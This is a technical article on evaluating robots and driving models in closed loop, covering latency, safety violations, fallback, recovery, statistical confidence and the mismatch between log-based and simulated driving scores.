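# Evaluating AI systems that act in the physical world: latency, safety violations, fallback and recovery

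## What a closed loop is and what must be measured in one

AI systems can drive cars, move robot arms and control industrial processes. Most of them rely on a machine-learning model. The standard way to test such a model is to run it on a fixed set of recorded examples and count how many of its outputs match the right answers. This works well for a program that labels photographs, but less well for a robot, because its outputs move objects that its camera will record a moment later. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), starts from the fact that a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations available for its next decision. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

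A robot arm picks items off a conveyor belt. A camera above the belt captures an image (sensing). A model estimates from the image what is on the belt and where (inference). The model, or a program downstream of it, selects a movement (decision), and motors carry it out (action). The cycle repeats with a new image twenty times a second. The learned model or program that turns observations into actions is called the control policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the brush in the left bin", and output robot actions. The belt keeps moving throughout the cycle. At 12 metres a minute, it would travel 20 centimetres a second, or one centimetre per cycle.

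### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy here means how well a model's outputs on recorded data match the reference answers. For a robot arm, the reference is usually the movement a human demonstrator made at the same point in the recording. Scoring a model this way is called open-loop evaluation because its outputs don't affect the next image, which is already recorded.

Such scores can be poor predictors of performance on the real machine. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison from SIMPLER, a project that tests robot control policies in simulation, covering six trained models and three kinds of task. Error on recorded demonstrations was only weakly related to success on the real robot, with an average correlation of 0.31. Success in the simulator, where a policy's actions affect what happens next, had a correlation of 0.92. The recorded test used just 25 demonstrations, all from the training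 data, so a better one might have predicted real success more accurately. Testing on fixed data can also reverse the ranking of policies. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), the control policy that looked least sensitive to faulty readings on fixed data was the most fragile in closed loop. Work on driving has found a similar gap between scores on recorded logs and actual driving performance.

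This is partly because errors accumulate. Suppose the arm needs 100 steps to clear a tray and performs each one correctly 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and one error ruins the run, the chance of clearing the tray is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Both of those assumptions are doubtful. Steps are often not independent, because an error puts the robot in a situation that its training data covered badly. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models this simply, with every error adding a fixed amount to the error rate of all later steps. If the rate starts at 1% and each error adds five percentage points, every step fails after twenty errors. The share of runs with no errors is still 37%, since nothing compounds before the first error, but the other 63% get much worse. For control policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2010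 result that errors can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes even worse cases, in which the error in closed loop is exponentially larger than the error on the expert's own data.

The assumption that one error ruins the run is too pessimistic, however, because the system can sometimes recover. An arm that misses a brush by a centimetre gets a new image a twentieth of a second later and may correct itself. If it recovers from nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps end the run, and the chance of clearing the tray rises from 37% to 90%. Cutting the error rate per step tenfold would give the same gain, but an accuracy score would not reflect the gain from recovery. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) notes, though, that a control policy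 often cannot recover on its own once it has drifted away from the situations it was trained on.

### The world moves while the model computes

Accuracy also has no clock in it. A correct answer about where the brush is becomes a wrong answer if it arrives late.

Inference latency, the time from giving a model an observation to receiving its output, is only one of the delays in the loop. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured several of the others on a real robot. The camera's timestamp lagged the actual image by 17.7 milliseconds, reading the image out took 32.8, the model took 61.6, and the robot's motion lagged the command by 15.3. These delays add up to about 127 milliseconds, without any network transfer or queueing, and the model accounts for roughly half. In that time, the brush on the belt in the example moves 2.5 centimetres. Wu and colleagues also made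 the model 2.8 times faster, which reduces the sum of the four delays by only about a third.

Many models are too slow to run at every step, so they output an action chunk, a sequence of future actions from one run of the model. If the arm executes ten actions over half a second, the first is based on an image 127 milliseconds old, and the last on the same image when it is 577 milliseconds old. Observation staleness, the average time between capturing an observation and executing an action based on it, is then about 350 milliseconds, during which the belt moves seven centimetres. A control policy can learn to aim ahead of a steadily moving object, but not of a brush that starts to roll after the camera has taken its picture.

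In *RealtimeWAM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a nearly controlled test of how much latency matters. They cut one robot model's computation time from 673 to 63 milliseconds without retraining it. On simulated benchmarks, the slow version succeeded 87.9% of the time and the fast version 87.4%. On a real arm, with 50 trials each, both hung a stationary mug on a rack 82% of the time. With a tennis ball on a moving belt, the slow version succeeded in 16% of trials and the fast one in 76%.

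In *Realtime-VLA FLASH* (Niu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an arm sorted toy dogs and hairbrushes from a belt running at 10 to 15 metres a minute. With slower inference, the arm mostly reached for where the object had been, and the gripper arrived behind it or closed too late. *DrivingBench* (2026) puts vision-language models in control of a real Toyota Corolla. The car travelled a median of about four metres between the last image that the model Astra received and the acceptance of its next motion command.

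### Four families of measure

What one needs to know beyond accuracy falls into four families of measure.

| Family | Question | On the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Does the system act in time? | Age of the image when the gripper closes; share of responses that come too late |
| Safety violations | How often, and how badly, does it cross a stated limit? | Times per 1,000 picks that the arm exceeds its speed limit near a person, and by how much |
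| Fallback | What does it do when it cannot continue safely? | Whether it stops, what happens to the item it holds, how long the line stands still |
| Recovery | After a failure, does it still finish the task? | Share of missed grasps that the arm turns into completed picks |

None of these measures replaces the success rate, and a good result in one can come at the expense of another. For example, an arm that stops at every doubtful image will have no safety violations on record, but it will also leave the belt full. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey mostly of software agents, recommends for similar reasons that evaluators report latency and safety violations alongside success.

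### Averages, tails and bounds

The choice of statistic affects the result more for timing than for any other family of measurements. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 runs of the arm's model take 40 milliseconds and the remaining one takes a full second. At 20 decisions a second, the one-second delay occurs every 50 seconds on average, or 72 times an hour. Each time, the belt carries the brush 20 centimetres before the arm responds. Yet the average run time is only 41 milliseconds, and the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of runs do not exceed, is 40, so both statistics look excellent despite the delays.

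Even rare delays can matter because harm often rises sharply once a delay passes some threshold. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving models with artificial delay. The models completed at least 91% of routes with delays of up to 100 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds they completed at most 8%, and collision rates were at least 83%. A useful timing requirement therefore specifies a deadline and a tolerated probability of missing it, as Gao and colleagues' does. If the arm's gripper can tolerate an error of four centimetres, and the control policy does not aim ahead, the deadline is 200 milliseconds. The number to report is then the share of responses that miss this deadline under a realistic load.

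Another option is to report the observed maximum, which is the slowest response in the test, but this depends on how long the test ran. A ten-second trial of the arm contains 200 decisions and has an 82% chance of missing the one-second delay. Measurement covers only some of the possible executions, so the observed maximum will generally underestimate the true worst case, as Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, a survey of methods for computing limits on execution time. To find a proven upper bound, an analyst examines the program's possible paths together with a model of the hardware, without running the program, and computes a time that no execution can exceed. The bound usually lies above the true worst case, sometimes far above. This analysis is hard for modern processors because the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders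 of magnitude depending on what the processor did just before.

Even a proven bound on computation time does not by itself bound the worst-case response time, which is the longest time that can pass between an event in the world and the system's physical reaction. In the earlier example of the arm that plans in half-second chunks, the brush might slip just after the camera takes the image for one chunk. The slip would first appear in the image for the next chunk, half a second later, and the arm would react 127 milliseconds after that. The total is about 630 milliseconds, roughly ten times the model's own latency, even though every component is working normally.

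Designing for the slowest case can worsen performance the rest of the time. For example, training an automated driving agent to leave enough time for rare long delays makes it drive less efficiently and less comfortably when there are no such delays (*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, 2026).

### Hard limits and soft limits

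A safety constraint is a stated limit that the system must not cross, such as a maximum force or speed, a minimum distance, or a traffic rule. A safety violation occurs when the system crosses that limit, whether or not harm follows. If the arm swings past a worker's hand at twice the permitted speed without touching it, that is still a violation.

A system must respect a hard limit at every moment but may occasionally cross a soft one, at a penalty that the designer measures and tries to keep low. Deadlines can also be hard or soft. A common way of training robots for safety gives them a budget of expected violations per run, which is a soft limit. Suppose a robot arm is allowed an average of 0.1 collisions per run. Over 100 runs, it could meet that budget with one collision in each of ten runs, or with ten collisions in a single run. As Gao and colleagues point out, meeting such a budget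 does not guarantee safety in any individual run.

Counting violations of a hard limit has a weakness too, because it detects trouble late. A robot arm can be inside its permitted area but already moving too fast to stop before the edge. Robot benchmarks use several formal measures of how often, how far and for how long a robot crosses a limit.

### Fallback and recovery

Fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue its normal task safely. The arm might slow down, hold still, set the item down or call a member of staff. For an automated vehicle, the usual goal is a minimal risk condition, which is the stable, stopped state the vehicle reaches when a trip cannot or should not continue.

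Stopping is not always safe. Gao and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls over. Cutting the power to an arm may release whatever it is holding, so the standards for industrial machinery distinguish three stops: cutting power at once, braking and then cutting power, and braking with the power left on. An evaluation of fallback must check what state the system ends up in and how long it stays there, not only count successful stops.

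Recovery goes further than fallback. It means returning from a failure to a state from which the task can be completed, and then completing it. Suppose the arm drops a bottle. If it halts, it has used a fallback. If it then finds the bottle, grips it again and puts it in the bin, it has recovered. If a worker picks up the bottle and presses restart, the job gets done, but the record should show that a human did part of it.

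The recovery rate is the share of failures after which the system still completes its task. It should be reported with the number of failures, because a system that rarely fails can have a low recovery rate and still complete more tasks. For example, a robot arm that fumbles 100 of 1,000 picks and recovers 90 of them has a recovery rate of 90% and loses 10 items, while one that fumbles five of 1,000 and recovers none has a recovery rate of zero but loses only five.

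### What zero failures proves

Serious failures are rare in a decent system, so many tests end without one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance is 5%, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

Ten clean picks in a row are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%. A thousand clean picks lower that limit to 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the arm drops fewer than one item in a million would take about three million picks without a drop, which is almost six months of continuous running at one pick every five seconds.

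The same arithmetic applies to zero successes. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, the two slower systems grasped nothing in ten attempts per object at 15 metres a minute, and the fastest grasped two toy dogs and one hairbrush. A system that misses ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. The steady decline in all three systems' success as the belt speeds up is better evidence. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, estimates that with ten trials a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about single tasks.

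The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A run of 1,000 steps is one trial. A hundred picks made on one afternoon, under one lamp and with one operator, may provide no more evidence than far fewer independent trials. Outside the laboratory, where nobody sets up trials, exposure replaces n, and one divides the number of events by miles, hours or encounters. What to count also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) argues that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. If the arm's thousand picks without a failure involved only ten kinds of item, they are good evidence about those ten kinds. But for the share of new kinds on which the arm would fail, n is ten and the upper limit is again 26%, even if the ten were chosen at random.

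## Driving models scored on recorded logs and then on driving

In the SIMPLER comparison of robot control policies, a policy's error on recorded demonstrations was only weakly related to its success. Driving research offers much more evidence about this relationship. Large recordings of human driving, called logs, are public, and so is CARLA, a simulator in which a model can drive through towns with other traffic. Researchers can therefore score the same model on the logs and on its driving in the simulator.

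### Distance from the human's path

A driving model typically takes camera images, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". It outputs a path, which is a list of points where the car should be over the next few seconds. To score the path on a log, evaluators measure the straight-line distance between each point and the human driver's position at that moment. The mean of these distances is the average displacement error, and the distance at the last point is the final displacement error. If a model's points lie 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 metres from the human's after one, two and three seconds, the average error is 0.6 metres and the final error is 1.1 metres.

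Displacement error is quick to compute and easy to reproduce, but it ignores what lies around the car. A path that runs 0.6 metres closer to a cyclist than the recorded path gets the same score as one that runs 0.6 metres further away. Yang, Wang and colleagues add in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that two paths can have similar errors when one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

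### Route completion and penalties

In simulation, the model drives the car itself. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score of a route as the percentage that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark that runs in CARLA, averages this over 220 short routes:

DS = (1/n) × Σᵢ (RCᵢ × Πⱼ pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of routes, RCᵢ is the percentage of route i that the car completes, and each pᵢⱼ is the factor for one infraction on that route. *SafeDrive* (2026), which presents a driving model of the same name, lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for any other collision and 0.70 for running a red light.

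In an example with three routes, the car finishes the first cleanly and scores 100. It finishes the second but hits another car and runs a red light, so it scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. It gets stuck halfway through the third without an infraction and scores 50. The driving score is the average, 64. The success rate is one in three because it counts only routes finished in time and without infractions. A car that hits another vehicle, recovers and finishes still fails the route, so the success rate does not measure recovery.

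Multiplying penalties can reward a car for stopping early. A car that completes half the route without an infraction has 50 points. If it is likely to hit one vehicle and run one red light in the second half, finishing would bring 42, so it would score higher by stopping at halfway. CARLA's organisers switched to a linear penalty because entrants could raise their scores by looking for the best moment to stop. According to *SimLingo* (2025), the problem arises only on long routes, and Bench2Drive's are about 150 metres.

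Driving slowly can also raise a model's score, since it makes other traffic easier to deal with. CARLA penalizes slow driving by a further factor of 0.70. Bench2Drive leaves that factor out, reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.89 under CARLA's rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

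### Why the two scores disagree

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored several driving programs against recorded logs and on simulated driving. They used nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The log score compares the path a program plans for the next eight seconds with the path the human drove. For the driving score, the program controls the car in a 15-second simulation that starts from a recorded scene. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. All scores run from 0 to 100.

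| What controls the car | Log score | Driving score, traffic replayed | Driving score, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small learned model | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based program | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, a mixture of the two | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The learned model beat the rule-based one by 44 points on the log but lost by about 40 when driving. One reason is that a model's own driving determines the situations it meets, while on a log every prediction starts from where the human was. In one scenario that Dauner and colleagues illustrate, PDM-Open planned along the human's lane and scored high on the log. When it drove, it was extrapolating its own errors after half a second, and it eventually left the road.

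In the same scenario, a simpler rule-based driver chose a different lane from the human's and stayed on the road throughout. It scored low on the recorded log because displacement error counts any departure from the human's path as error.

The last row of the table is a car that repeats the human's recorded path, so its log score is perfect by definition. Its driving score falls to 80 once the traffic reacts, because the other vehicles no longer do what the human was responding to. On a log, the other vehicles can't react, so if a model plans to cut in front of a car, the recorded car keeps to its original path.

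PDM-Hybrid has the same driving scores as PDM-Closed, but its score on recorded logs is 42 points higher, twice that of PDM-Closed. Dauner and colleagues added a learned correction to the part of each plan after the first two seconds. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the correction raises the log score without changing how the car drives.

The benchmark may somewhat favour rule-based drivers. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, warns that the reactive traffic follows much the same rule as these drivers, which could give them an unfair advantage. But PDM-Closed's lead is just as large when the traffic replays its recorded movements, so the shared rule can't explain much of that lead. A better objection is that PDM-Closed chooses among its plans with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's driving score. All the programs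 also received perfect information about the road and the other vehicles, which no real car has.

### How errors can grow with the square of the horizon

The 2010 result mentioned earlier, by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, puts a ceiling on the harm that a model's own errors can do. Suppose a model makes T decisions in a drive (T is the horizon) and errs with probability at most ε at each one, in the situations that an expert driver would reach. Count one unit of cost for every step that the car spends in trouble. Until its first error, the model is still in situations the expert would reach, so the chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case, the car stays in trouble from then on. An error at the first step then costs T units, one at the second step costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most:

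ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With one error per 1,000 decisions, the upper limit is about 5 bad steps in a drive of 100 decisions and about 20 in a drive of 200.

This argument assumes that the penalty for a single step has an upper limit and that ε is measured in the situations the expert encountered, which are the ones a log records. It assumes nothing about how the model behaves after an error, so it must cover the worst case. If the car always returns to a familiar situation within k steps, each error adds at most about k units to the total penalty, which then grows only in proportion to T.

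Recovery is hard to learn from ordinary logs. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that if the expert always drove near the middle of the road, the model has never seen how to return from the edge. They describe a remedy called DAgger, in which the model does some of the driving during data collection and the expert supplies the right action for the situations the model gets into.

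### Steering models in 2018

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in CARLA. They compared each model's squared steering error on recorded driving with the share of 25 trips that it completed. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the correlation had an absolute value of only 0.39. That figure covers only the half of the models with the lowest error on recorded driving, and narrowing the range this way tends to weaken a correlation. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

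Adding camera views to the recordings raised the correlation with driving performance more than changing the error formula did. Replacing squared error with absolute error raised it to 0.61, while keeping squared error and adding recordings from two side cameras raised it to 0.77. The side views resemble what a car sees when it has strayed from its lane, so they test the model in some of the situations that its own errors would create.

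Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether the scores could be used to pick the best-driving version of a model. Choosing by squared error gave the right version in 6 of 12 comparisons, and choosing by a measure that counts large relative errors gave it in 10. These networks steered using images from a single moment, and an expert program controlled the throttle and brake, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models.

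### Driving without looking

By 2023, the usual test for models that plan whole paths was nuScenes, a set of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received no camera images, only 21 numbers describing the car's recent motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading camera-based model.

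Zhai and colleagues derived the command from where the car went in the next three seconds, so it contained some information about the path the network had to predict. Without the command, the error was still only 0.35 metres. The network's planned paths led to slightly more collisions, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their model an impractical toy.

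Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving. A rule that continues straight at the current speed had an average error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD, a camera-based model, without data on the car's own motion. Feeding VAD blank images barely worsened its paths. Li and colleagues also measured how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. The rate was 2.93% for a network that knew only the car's motion and the driving command, and 1.59% for UniAD with motion data.

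Such a network also scores badly on harder recordings. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 3.64 metres for Zhai and colleagues' model on Bench2Drive's recordings, the largest of any model it lists. The model also had the lowest driving score, 18.05, and completed no route successfully. *DriveE2E* (2025) also ranks it last on both measures, and argues that log scores are still of some use when the scenes are varied and difficult.

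But detecting a driving model that can't see is an easy test. Guo and colleagues' comparison also includes UniAD, with an error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of 45.81, and a version of TCP, with an error of 1.96 metres and a driving score of 49.30. TCP drove about as well as UniAD even though its plans were almost three times as far from the expert's.

### Adding safety checks to the log

NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark built on nuPlan's recordings, replaces the distance to the human's path with a set of checks. It favours scenes in which the car's past motion doesn't reveal what it will do next. The model produces one four-second plan, a simulated car follows it, and other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is:

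NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever less than a second from a collision at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
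- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed estimates the car could safely cover.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the car accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply and 1 otherwise.

A plan that passes every check but makes only 40% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. A plan that makes full progress but hits another car scores 0. Under this scoring, valid alternatives to the human's driving are largely no longer penalized. The other two causes of disagreement remain, because the plan still starts from the human's position and the traffic still does not react.

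### Eight models and twenty checkpoints

Wang and colleagues examined 15 models and found eight with published scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For displacement error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven models, but the scores they print yield −0.14. Both figures are compatible with no relation.

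NAVSIM's score is clearly the better predictor, but its 0.90 correlation comes from only eight models, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the correlation also depends on the weaker models. Among the five models with the highest NAVSIM scores, it is only 0.6, which is the more relevant figure for a developer choosing between good models. Driving scores in CARLA vary by about five points between runs of the same model, and most published scores come from a single run. Wang and colleagues also tried several simpler formulas, including just DAC + EP, and each gave the same 0.90, so the sample is too small to show which formula is best.

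The model from *SafeDrive* ranks third of the eight on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they say the Bench2Drive scores they used exclude those penalties. *SafeDrive* lists a penalty for slow driving, so its score may have been calculated under the stricter rules. If so, adding the eight points that Hydra-NeXt gained from the rule change would raise the score from 66.77 to about 75 and move the model into fourth place.

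Some of the separate checks predicted driving better than others. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, while the collision check had only 0.45. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference to rank them by.

Guo and colleagues scored 20 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of two versions of their iPad model on recordings, using NAVSIM-style checks. They then had each copy drive in Bench2Drive. Copies with higher total scores or progress scores on the recordings tended to drive better, but copies that did better on the collision and time-to-collision checks tended to drive worse.

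The suggested explanation is that the recorded traffic does not react. If one copy pulls into a gap in traffic on the log, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits it. In the simulator, the car behind brakes and the copy gets through. A more timid copy avoids the collision on the log but may get stuck when it drives.

This would matter less in a comparison of eight very different models, whose driving scores run from 46 to 89, because a much better model is probably better at most things, including avoiding collisions. Late checkpoints of one model are likely to be closer in ability, so differences in boldness could matter more. This explanation fits a Waymo study that Wang and colleagues cite, in which log error and driving failures fell together within one model family as Waymo increased data and computing power. Those increases presumably produced a wide range of ability. Nobody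 in these studies tested the explanation directly. One test would be to score the 20 checkpoints' plans again, against traffic that brakes.

Chance could also account for some of the conflict. The 95% interval for Wang and colleagues' collision correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so their data do not rule out a negative correlation. Even with 20 independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and copies from the same training run are not independent.

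The results for the eight models support using a NAVSIM score to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between close rivals. The results for the 20 checkpoints give a reason not to select a checkpoint by its collision record on the log alone, at least for iPad. Both studies use Bench2Drive for their driving tests. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that each Bench2Drive route contains exactly one dangerous scenario and that models train in the towns where they are later tested. Small errors also have little time to build up on a 150-metre route. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends pairing them with at least one test in which the traffic reacts.

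Neither study compared collisions on the log with collisions during the drive. The driving score combines collisions with progress. A car that hits another vehicle and then finishes the route gets 60 points, while one that never leaves the start gets none. A log check could therefore predict collisions well but correlate only weakly with the driving score.

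## How inference delay affects robot arms reaching for moving targets

Most simulation benchmarks for robot arms pause the simulated world during inference, as Chen, Zhang and Li point out in *Reflex* (2026). Even a closed-loop test can therefore leave out the model's computing time. A control policy that takes two seconds to choose a movement then scores the same as an equally accurate one that takes 20 milliseconds.

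Inference delay makes little difference when the objects lie still. In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) made a real robot wait up to two extra seconds for each action chunk while it worked in a scene where little else moved. It succeeded in nine or ten of ten attempts at every delay. A slow model makes such a task take longer but rarely makes it fail, so an average over mostly static tasks can hide the value of speed. In *ElegantVLA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) nearly doubled a robot's control rate, from 13.8 to 26.3 steps a second, but average success over six tasks rose only from 61.7% to 65.0%. The gains were visible when the robot handled items moving along a conveyor belt.

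### Scoring an answer when it arrives

The same problem came up earlier in research on cameras for driving. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) tested programs that find cars, pedestrians and other objects in street video. At each frame, they compared the program's most recent output with where the objects were in that frame, whereas the usual score compares the output with the frame the program processed. Slow programs therefore lost points when objects moved before the output was ready.

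Average precision, a standard detection score that runs from 0 to 100, fell from 38.0 to 6.2. Tracking the objects, forecasting their motion and choosing which frames to process raised it to 17.8. Simulating unlimited hardware raised it only to 20.3. Sometimes it was best to wait for the next frame before processing anything. Suppose a program needs 40 milliseconds per frame, the latest frame is already 30 milliseconds old and a new one is due in three. Waiting for the new frame delays the result by three milliseconds but cuts the age of its data on arrival from 70 milliseconds to 40.

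The video was a recording, so this evaluation was still open-loop, although it was timed. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a timed, closed-loop evaluation, where a robot arm that misses a moving bowl has to continue from the situation the miss created.

### Four tasks with a moving target

Wen and colleagues started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They chose tasks that current models complete about 97% of the time when nothing moves, so that incompetence at the basic task would not pass for an effect of latency. Then they set the target moving at a constant speed along a closed, nearly elliptical path:

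- **Release:** the arm picks up a package of cream cheese and drops it into a moving basket 12.2 centimetres wide.
- **Set-down:** the arm places a bowl on a moving plate, with the bowl's centre within 3 centimetres of the plate's.
- **Grasping:** the arm picks up a bowl that is riding on a moving cabinet and puts it on a stationary plate.
- **Drawer-opening:** the arm takes hold of a drawer handle on a moving cabinet and pulls the drawer open.

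Three VLAs controlled the arm: π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia, and MolmoAct2. The arm executed 20 actions a second. Target speeds ranged from 0.001 to 0.2 metres a second and latencies from 0 to 250 milliseconds, with 200 attempts at each setting.

All three models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, so motion alone made the task harder. With no latency, π0.5's success rate at set-down fell from 93.5% when the plate barely moved to 71.5% when it moved at 0.1 metres a second. The effect of latency is therefore the difference in success rate between two latencies at the same speed. An attempt failed if the task was unfinished after 600 actions. The time the arm spent waiting for the model did not count towards this limit, although it would count on a real production line.

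### Three ways to schedule inference

The effect of a given latency depends on what the arm does while the model computes. The execution horizon H is the number of actions the arm executes from one chunk before switching to the next, and L is the inference latency in control steps.

In synchronous execution, the camera takes an image, the arm holds still for L steps while the model computes, and the arm then executes H actions. The first action comes L steps after the image and the last comes L + H − 1 steps after it. The average of these ages is the observation staleness:

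(H − 1)/2 + L

Lazy asynchronous execution removes the pause. The model starts computing when L actions of the current chunk are left, so the new chunk arrives just as the old one runs out. The first L actions of the new chunk belong to steps that have already passed, so the arm skips them and executes the next H. These actions happen between L and L + H − 1 steps after the image, so they are as stale as before.

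In continuous asynchronous execution, the model starts again as soon as it has finished. A new chunk arrives every L steps. The arm skips its first L actions and executes the next L, at ages from L to 2L − 1, which gives an average of:

(3L − 1)/2

This is (H − L)/2 steps fresher than the other two modes, so the advantage exists only while L is less than H.

Take H = 5 and L = 2, with steps of 50 milliseconds and a target moving at 0.1 metres a second:

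| Execution mode | Arm during inference | Average staleness | Target's movement in that time | Model runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Holds still | 4 steps, 200 ms | 2 cm | 2.9 |
| Lazy asynchronous | Keeps moving | 4 steps, 200 ms | 2 cm | 4 |
| Continuous asynchronous | Keeps moving | 2.5 steps, 125 ms | 1.25 cm | 10 |

At a latency of one step, continuous execution has a staleness of 50 milliseconds. Synchronous execution averages 100 milliseconds even with no latency, because it executes five actions per image. Continuous execution needs more computing power, however, because it runs the model far more often.

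Latencies quoted in steps are not always comparable between studies. *DEFLECT* (2026) reports that π0.5 takes 57, 79 or 152 milliseconds on three different graphics cards, and rounds these up to two, three and five steps at 30 steps a second. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) rounds down, which would make the same latencies one, two and four steps. That paper also leaves out the delay before the image reaches the model. On the robot that Wu and colleagues measured, camera delays and the motors' response added about 66 milliseconds to the model's own latency. A target moving at 0.1 metres a second travels another 0.66 centimetres in that time.

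### Old images and idle arms

With synchronous execution and a target moving at 0.1 metres a second, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut π0.5's success rate at set-down from 71.5% to 40.5%, but at grasping only from 86.5% to 74.0%. If the 200 attempts at each setting were independent, each figure has a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points. Both falls, and the difference between them, are too large to be due to chance. When the target barely moved, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed the success rate by only a few points on any of the tasks.

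Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to two causes, one of which is the age of the images. If the images are 200 milliseconds older, the plate has moved another 2 centimetres, which is two-thirds of the error that set-down allows. The same error matters much less for release because the basket has a wide opening.

The other cause is that the arm pauses. The models learned from stationary scenes, so they move the arm at nearly the same speed regardless of how fast the target moves. With a 200-millisecond inference delay, a synchronous arm is idle for four of every nine steps. In the release task, the pauses cut the arm's average approach speed by 34%, and it fell behind the basket.

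Comparing the synchronous and lazy modes helps to separate the effects of stale images and pauses, because the images are equally stale in both modes but only the synchronous mode pauses. With targets moving at 0.1 metres a second and a delay of 200 milliseconds, switching π0.5 from synchronous to lazy execution raised its success at release from 48.5% to 81.5%, so most of the loss there came from pauses. Drawer-opening, which needs sustained pulling, also recovered almost completely. Set-down and grasping gained more from fresher images, and only when the delay was short. With continuous execution and a delay of 50 milliseconds, set-down success at 0.125 metres a second rose from 51.5% to 70.0%. At 200 milliseconds, neither asynchronous mode reliably restored success on these two tasks.

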